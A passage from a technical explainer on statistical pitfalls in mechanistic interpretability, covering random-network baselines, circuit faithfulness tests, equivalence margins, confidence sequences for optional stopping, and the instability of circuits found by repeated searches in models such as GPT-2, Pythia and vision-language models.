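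Another control is to insert random activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) applied this control to several heads at once on 32 arithmetic word problems. On average, it recovered -0.3% of the gap between runs with and without step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that random activations did not consistently push the model towards the answer, although large effects in opposite directions could also average out to nearly zero.

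### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond to the photographs, because the analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error with BERT, an early language model, using randomly set weights. The paper correlates the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences with whether each review was positive. Many combinations of layer and activation pattern pass an uncorrected 5% test, even though the network has learned nothing. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these correlations.

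Correction doesn't solve a harder problem, which is that a random network can carry real information. The words in a review partly reveal its sentiment, and some of that survives a pass through random layers. The paper therefore proposes repeating the whole analysis on $B$ networks with fresh random weights and computing

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

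The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Sentiment probes did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, the test found a difference only in the middle layers.

Patching a random network would show which results follow from the architecture alone, such as the full recovery from patching the last token's residual stream after the last layer. It is a weaker check on a single head. A random network can't do the task, so its total effect is usually close to zero and normalised effects become unstable. If a trained head has a larger effect than its random counterparts, that effect depends on training, but the same may be true of many other heads.

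The number of random networks, $B$, limits how small the p-value can be. With $B$ = 20, the smallest possible value is 0.048, and a Bonferroni correction over 144 heads would need at least 2,879 networks. It takes much less compute to record the largest effect over all heads in each random network and compare the trained model's largest effect with those, because this requires one test instead of 144.

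### Circuits against random circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared circuits with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had a chosen number of connections. They tested two circuits known to be correct, because the transformers were compiled from short programs, and four that researchers had found in trained models.

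Each comparison used 100 random circuits to test whether the candidate was more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% level, the candidate had to beat at least 96 of the 100. Larger random circuits are harder to beat, because a few randomly chosen connections rarely do anything useful. The circuits for indirect object identification and for naming a later year beat random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections.

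The results were less clear when the researchers removed circuits. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer stood out. For the two GPT-2 tasks, replacing the entire model's activations with those from another prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing 26 heads to all 144.

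Shi and colleagues also tested for unnecessary connections. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's new connections and measured the change, as a baseline for a connection that presumably does nothing. They then compared each of the circuit's own connections with 1,000 or 10,000 of these baseline measurements and applied a Bonferroni correction. They could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for indirect object identification without much loss of faithfulness, and about 50% from the circuit for later years. The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix contradicts this, reporting that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the baseline.

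In this test, the null hypothesis is that a connection matters, so a circuit passes when the test finds no evidence against any of its connections. A Bonferroni correction therefore makes it easier for a circuit to pass, whereas it normally makes a claim harder to establish. Small samples also make it easier to pass, and the same is true in the researchers' test of whether a circuit performs as well as the full model. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real failure.

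The four circuits were clearly not equivalent to the full model. If a circuit were equivalent, it should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts. The circuit for indirect object identification did better on 24%, and the other three did better on 3% to 10%.

### Effects too small to matter

With enough pairs, the interval for almost any head's effect will exclude zero. If the standard deviation is 0.25, 10,000 independent pairs give a standard error of 0.0025. A mean effect of 0.01 would then have an interval of 0.005 to 0.015, which excludes zero even though the patch multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

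The opposite mistake is to treat an interval that includes zero as proof that a head does nothing. An equivalence test avoids both mistakes by using a margin, the largest effect the researcher would consider negligible. The effect is practically equivalent to zero if its whole 90% interval lies between the negative and positive values of the margin. The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

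The invented head's 95% t interval runs from 0.01 to 0.37. Because the interval includes values on both sides of the 0.10 margin, more pairs are needed to tell whether the effect is negligible.

Choosing the margin is difficult. Kousar and Zia set it at 0.10 percentage points of accuracy after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the runs with several, partly because the damage from two equally valid shuffles of the same block often differed by more than that. They also note that a fixed margin favours models in which shuffling does little damage. Relative to total damage, content effects were 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 in Swin-T, an attention-only classifier with a similar layout, and 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

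Patching studies could set a margin in similar ways, such as a small percentage of the mean total effect or the typical spread between shuffled patches. They could also base it on how large an effect would change the model's answer. Of the nine invented pairs in which the corrupted run favours the corrupted answer, pair 7 is closest to changing, and it would need a rise of more than 0.5. A researcher who cares about changed answers could therefore reasonably set aside a head with a mean effect of 0.19, though it may still matter as one of many contributors.

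### Adding pairs until the interval excludes zero

Adding pairs until the interval excludes zero raises the false-positive rate. If the true effect is zero and a researcher checks the interval after every 100 pairs, stopping once it excludes zero, a 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 14% with up to five checks and about 19% with up to ten. With unlimited pairs, the interval is certain to exclude zero eventually.

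The simplest remedy is to fix the number of pairs in advance. Another is to plan a few looks and divide the error rate between them, for example 1% at each of five. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence sequences, which allow any number of looks. An ordinary 95% interval has to contain the true value at one planned sample size. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that all contain it at once with the stated probability:

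$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 0.95$$

If every interval is right, so is the one at which the researcher happens to stop.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% error among all possible sample sizes, allowing $0.05 \times 6/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at size $n$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the interval at each size, using the range of the scores but not their spread. For scores between 0 and 1, the half-width after 2,000 pairs is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a Hoeffding interval at a sample size fixed in advance.

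A second construction is usually much narrower. For every candidate value $m$ of the true mean, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore keeps every $m$ for which the money has stayed below 20 units. When the scores vary little, the money grows quickly for wrong values of $m$, so the interval shrinks quickly.

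Both constructions assume that pairs are drawn independently from a stated population and that scores fall within known limits. They also assume one target chosen in advance, so a search over 144 heads still needs a correction. With a Bonferroni correction, the gambler's money would have to reach 2,880 units instead of 20, which would take very roughly 2.7 times as many pairs.

Asiaee satisfies the limits by clipping the normalised effect to between 0 and 1. That suits large effects, but clipping at zero biases small averages upwards, so the sequence could eventually exclude zero even if the true mean were zero. It would be better to clip the patching effect symmetrically, for example at -1 and 1 logits, and rescale it so that zero becomes 0.5. The Hoeffding version would then need about 19,000 pairs for a half-width of 0.05 logits, so only the betting version is practical.

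Asiaee tested the method on indirect object identification by restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The table shows how many pairs were needed for the lower end of a 95% confidence sequence to pass 0.90 or 0.95, with a limit of 2,000 pairs.

| Heads restored | Mean clipped effect | Pairs to pass 0.90, Hoeffding | Pairs to pass 0.90, betting | Pairs to pass 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
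| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding version never passed 0.95. After 2,000 pairs, its half-width was about 0.070, compared with about 0.005 for the betting version. These conditions favour betting, because clipped scores close to 1 vary little. The experiment doesn't show how many pairs a head with a small effect would need.

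Asiaee checked the error rate on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, not on GPT-2. In each of 500 runs, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value fixed in advance. At the stopping point, the 95% betting sequence contained the true value in 96.6% of runs, and the Hoeffding sequence contained it in all of them.

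## Whether results hold on new samples of pairs

The direct way to check a bootstrap interval is to draw new pairs and rerun the experiment. The rerun can measure the same patch or repeat the whole search that selected the components. Averages for a fixed patch often stay similar on new pairs, but the list of components a search selects can change a great deal.

### A spatial task with three squares

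In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) study how models that accept images work out where objects are. A typical image shows three coloured squares in a row, and the model must name the colour of the square left of the middle one. Other versions use coloured shapes or pictures of objects, or stack the three items in a column.

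The researchers copy activations from a counterfactual image into the run on the original image. In one experiment, they copy activations from the counterfactual's right strip into the original's left strip, and from its left strip into the original's right strip. They choose the counterfactual so that each strip keeps a square of the same colour and only the position information changes. If the model uses that information, its answer should switch from the left square's colour to the right square's.

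In Qwen2-VL-7B, an open-weight model, swapping whole strips, including the background, switched the answer, but swapping only the tokens covering the squares didn't switch it reliably. The background tokens therefore seem to carry information about the positions of nearby objects.

Another experiment patches the residual stream at the last token. The paper describes its pairs as differing in exactly one factor, but here the counterfactual has both different colours and a question about a different direction. The second change helps distinguish three outcomes. In the paper's example, the model should answer "red" if the patch does nothing, "blue" if it transfers the position of the answer, and "black" if it transfers the counterfactual's answer. Patches in layers 0 to 19 left the original answer unchanged, those in layers 20 to 22 transferred the position, and those in layers 23 to 27 transferred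 the counterfactual's answer.

For each type of image and direction of question, Cui and colleagues aimed for 100 pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They averaged the probability of each predicted answer over the pairs and computed 95% percentile intervals from 2,000 resamples of whole pairs.

These pairs are not fully independent. Six colours in three fixed places allow only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 different images per arrangement, so the 200 images in 100 pairs must include repeats. The intervals are best read as describing new draws from the same six colours in the same layout.

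### Doubling the sample from 50 to 100 pairs

An earlier version of the study used 50 pairs per condition, so the researchers could compare the two sample sizes. There were 132 conditions, each a combination of experiment, model, image type and direction. For each condition, they took the layer where the patch had its largest effect, measured as the probability of the counterfactual answer minus that of the original answer. The table shows how much this peak effect changed in four of the five experiments.

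| Patch | Qwen2-VL-7B, median change | Qwen2-VL-7B, largest change | Gemma-3-4B, median change | Gemma-3-4B, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Whole strips | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| Squares or objects only | 0.044 | 0.190 | 0.061 | 0.234 |
| Squares or objects only, after removing position information | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.140 |

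The median change across all 132 conditions was 0.010. The researchers also ran permutation tests, which shuffle the pairs between the two samples and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Thirteen conditions had no new pairs to test. Of the other 119, five had p-values below 0.05, compared with about six expected by chance alone, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

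The small median change is stronger evidence of stability than the lack of significant differences. With 50 pairs in each sample, a test has 80% power only for differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. If the effects had a standard deviation of 0.5, a test would fail to detect a true difference of 0.2 about half the time.

The changes in the table can also understate how much two separate samples differ, because in some conditions the 100 pairs included the original 50. If the peak stays in the same layer, then

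$$\bar m_{50} - \bar m_{100} = \bar m_{\text{old}} - \frac{\bar m_{\text{old}} + \bar m_{\text{new}}}{2} = \frac{\bar m_{\text{old}} - \bar m_{\text{new}}}{2}.$$

A change of 0.010 would then correspond to a difference of 0.020 between the original and added pairs, and a change of 0.234 to a difference of 0.47. The permutation tests avoid this problem by comparing the 50 original pairs with the 50 added ones.

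Cui and colleagues also report that the 95% intervals from the two sample sizes overlapped in 129 of the 132 conditions. Where one sample contains the other, overlap was almost certain, because the intervals would separate only if the means were nearly five standard errors apart. One of the three exceptions came from the last-token experiment in Gemma, where no peak changed by more than 0.013 and no permutation test was significant at the 5% level. At least one of the two intervals there was probably too narrow, which can happen when almost every pair scores close to the maximum.

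The check also compares only the height of the peak. Choosing the peak and estimating its height from the same data biases the estimate upwards in each sample, so the two heights can agree and both be too high. If the peak were in layer 20 in one sample and layer 22 in the other, equal heights would still count as agreement, even though the last-token result is a claim about layers.

Both samples came from the same image generator, so their agreement is no evidence that the results hold for other kinds of image. Cui and colleagues tested other kinds separately and found much the same pattern with the squares arranged diagonally, and again with 15 realistic backgrounds.

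### Pairs the model gets wrong

Pixtral-12B answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly. If its errors were independent, about 30% of pairs would pass a two-sided filter. Cui and colleagues couldn't find 100 passing pairs for this model and kept the original 50. They couldn't generate more, perhaps because the number of possible images was limited.

Pixtral was also the only one of the five models that seemed to work differently. Swapping strips changed its answer only in layers 8 to 17 of its language part, while in the other four models the swap took effect at the input or in the first layers. The researchers infer that Pixtral's language layers work out the positions themselves, with little help from the image encoder. This is based on half as many pairs, all from images that Pixtral gets right.

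The filter removed even more pairs in an experiment on weakened models. To see whether the language layers of the other models could also work out positions, the researchers removed the position information from the image tokens. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for squares and 43% for objects, where guessing among the three items gives 33%. They then patched only pairs that the weakened model still answered correctly. Many conditions had far fewer than 100 such pairs, and some had none, so their plots are empty.

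Some of the remaining pairs are probably lucky guesses. If the weakened model either computes both answers in a pair correctly or guesses each one independently, guesses make up about 14% of the remaining pairs for squares and 40% for objects. In the rest, the language layers recovered the positions. The results therefore show how this backup works when it succeeds, while the accuracy figures are better evidence of how often it succeeds.

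Cui and colleagues tested failures with a different intervention. They trained linear probes to predict an object's position from its image tokens, then added the probes' directions to every image token to strengthen the position signal. The model answered questions about photographs, such as whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the options in both orders.

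| Result on photographs | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the intervention | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| Failures corrected, best strength for each image | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Failures corrected, best single strength | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Failures corrected, random directions at their best single strength | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| Failures corrected when retesting every image at strength 6 | 22.6% | 36.9% |
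| Correct answers lost in the same retest | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy after the same retest | 53.6% | 70.9% |

The second row is an upper bound because choosing the best strength for each image requires knowing the right answer. The comparison with random directions suggests that many failures involve a weak position signal. But a test on failures alone can't detect correct answers that become wrong. When the researchers retested every image, Gemma lost almost as many correct answers as it gained.

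This experiment doesn't measure the average patching effect for pairs the models got wrong, because adding a probe's direction is a different intervention from copying an activation. The strip swap has not been tested on those pairs.

### Repeating a whole circuit search

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for a circuit on different datasets. They began by computing the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, most likely for both indirect object identification and the later-year task. The paper is inconsistent about this, since its results section mentions only indirect object identification while the caption of the main figure names the later-year task. However, an appendix has a second figure for indirect object identification, and the limitations section lists both tasks.

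The standard deviation of these effects is often about half the mean, so averaging over 100 independent inputs would give a standard error of only about 5% of the mean. But measuring exact effects requires separate runs for every connection, so most searches use faster approximations based on gradients. For one of these, edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the standard error with 100 inputs would often be more than 10% of the mean.

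The researchers then made 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the full search on each, using a gradient method called EAP-IG. They covered indirect object identification, verb agreement and the later-year task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

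$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one search selects connections a, b, c and d, and another selects b, c, d and e, the two circuits share three of five distinct connections, so their overlap is 0.6. That can look low, since each circuit has only one connection that the other lacks. If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.561, each shares 72% of its connections with the other.

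The researchers also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows their published averages beside averages over the five model-task combinations for which they reported all three types of repetition. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Type of repetition | Overlap, published average | Overlap, five shared combinations | Circuit error, published average | Circuit error, five shared combinations |
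|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap datasets | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The published averages for paraphrases leave out verb agreement, where the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of inputs. Circuits from new datasets and circuits from paraphrases have almost the same error on the combinations common to both.

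The averages for the other two types of repetition include GPT-2 small on verb agreement. Its circuit had a single connection, and every search selected the same one, so the overlap was 1. Without that case, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

### Whether repeated pairs lower the overlap

A bootstrap resample repeats some pairs and omits others. The chance that a resample of size $n$ omits a given pair is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37% for large $n$, so each resample contains about 63% of the original pairs. This loss of variety is one possible explanation for the low overlap.

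That explanation is inconsistent with how averages vary. If a connection's effect has variance $\sigma^2$ across pairs, the difference between its means in two new datasets of size $n$ has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between its means in two resamples has almost the same variance. Resampling does make each mean a worse estimate of the population mean, raising the error variance from $\sigma^2/n$ to $2\sigma^2/n$. But half of that variance comes from the original sample, which all the resamples share, so it doesn't add to the differences between them. A search that ranks connections by their average score should therefore give similar overlap between resamples and between new datasets.

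The paper's own results suggest another cause. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the circuit error was 66% with bootstrap datasets and 15% with new ones. But one search on a dataset without resampling also gave an error of 65%, with a circuit of only seven connections. Because the error was high even without resampling, the bootstrap and new-dataset runs probably also differed in something else, such as the original data or the size of the circuits.

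The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 therefore can't be attributed solely to the difference between bootstrapping and fresh sampling. Isolating that difference would require the same number of pairs, the same search settings and the same circuit size for both.

### Stable averages and unstable lists

A small change in an average can move a component across a cut-off. Suppose a search keeps only heads with a mean effect of at least 0.20. The invented head, with a mean of 0.19 and a standard error of 0.075, would pass in about 47% of bootstrap resamples. Its estimated effect would be similar in many of the passing and failing resamples, but a list records only whether it passed.

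The instability grows when many components have similar effects. Suppose a search always returns 20 heads. Ten have large effects and always appear, and the other ten are the highest-scoring heads in that sample from a group of 20 with equal true effects. If those scores vary independently, two searches will share about 15 of the 25 heads that appear in either, an overlap of 0.60. The true effects are the same in both searches, and a larger sample wouldn't raise the overlap because there is no difference between the tied heads to detect.

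Cui and colleagues' averages and Méloux and colleagues' circuits are therefore compatible. The first study measured large effects at sites fixed in advance, apart from the peak layer. The second used a search that applied a cutoff to thousands of scores, many of them close together.

Some components can recur consistently even when the full list varies between samples. Méloux and colleagues counted how often each connection appeared in 330 circuits for the later-year task, found with varying data and settings. Of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Reporting these frequencies lets readers identify which components they can rely on, which they can't do from a single average overlap.

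The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In their bootstrap results, only the one-connection circuit passes, and the next highest value is 0.69. The threshold is stricter for small circuits, since replacing one of seven connections lowers the overlap to 0.75, while replacing ten of 90 lowers it only to 0.8.

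The search can also find different circuits when the pairs stay the same. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with nine levels of Gaussian noise, from 0.01 to 5, and repeated the search in GPT-2 small. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a noise level of about 0.2. They argue that researchers who change the noise level are asking a different question about the model, and recommend reporting results across a range of levels.

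### Different circuits for the same task

If two searches return different circuits, the model might have two mechanisms, or the searches might have found different parts of one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model must repeat the target. The researchers used five sets of words, four drawn from different bands of frequency in the training data and one mixed set as a control. For each set and each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, they ran the search three times on new sequences, which produced 75 circuits.

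| Model | Overlap between circuits from the same band | Overlap between circuits from different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The 95% interval for the gap excludes zero in every model, so word frequency affects the circuits. But the gap is at most 0.032, while two searches on the same frequency band disagree considerably. A researcher who ran one search per band could easily mistake ordinary variation between samples for a mechanism specific to rare words.

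To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took connections that appeared for only one band and added them to a core shared by all five sets. The average gain in accuracy on the other sets was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from, depending on the model, which suggests that the connections found for rare words weren't specific to rare words. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

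The band-specific connections were also unstable, with only 1–2% of them appearing in all three searches. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words.

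Similar accuracy could also mean that the test was too weak to detect separate mechanisms. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to answer from a memorised table. The same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. In the copying task, the procedure had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

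A common way to test a circuit keeps every outgoing connection from its components, including connections the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits also become identical under this method if their connections start from the same components, so the test can't show whether the differences between them matter.

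These experiments show that a difference between lists is poor evidence of a difference between mechanisms, but not that every unstable circuit is a valid alternative. The copying circuits recovered most of the models' accuracy, while Méloux and colleagues' Llama circuits for verb agreement usually disagreed with the full model. When circuits fail to reproduce a behaviour, variation among them is weak evidence about how the model produces it.

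### Failures hidden by a stable average

An average can be nearly the same in every sample even if the circuit fails in some cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for these cases in three published circuits. For each task, the researchers combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and replaced every activation outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. They then measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

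| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit for later years held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's. The worst case for indirect object identification was the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's most likely answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them".

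The researchers noticed that the worst cases for this circuit often involve a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same clean prompt. The remaining four of the ten all involve a basketball, so the ten cases alone are weak support for the idea. The paper offers further evidence in an appendix.

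The corrupted prompt can matter as much as the clean one. In seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit, the replacement activations came from the same corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit often answered "file" even though the word didn't appear in the clean prompt. Such a failure depends on both prompts, so testing the same clean prompt with a different corrupted prompt could miss it.

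Most of these combinations were not minimal pairs, because the two prompts could differ in their objects and places as well as their names. When the researchers matched the prompts as in the original studies, the average divergence fell. But the worst cases were still 15.5 standard deviations above the mean for indirect object identification and 10 for the docstring task, so the mismatched prompts don't explain all the failures.

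Small samples often miss rare failures. The largest of $n$ independent results exceeds the true 95th percentile with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, which reaches 95% at 59 pairs. Reaching the same probability for the 99th percentile takes 299 pairs. The million combinations in this study reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they aren't all independent. The researchers treat them as 1,000 independent results when they calculate how well the sample bounds the true percentiles.

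If 1% of pairs belong to a type on which a patch behaves differently, a sample of 100 pairs will contain none of them 37% of the time, and resampling it cannot add any. Even a sample that includes one or two would have nearly the same mean, so two samples of 100 can agree closely whether or not such a type exists. Looking at the worst pairs individually, or building extra pairs of a suspect type, is a better way to find one than comparing samples.
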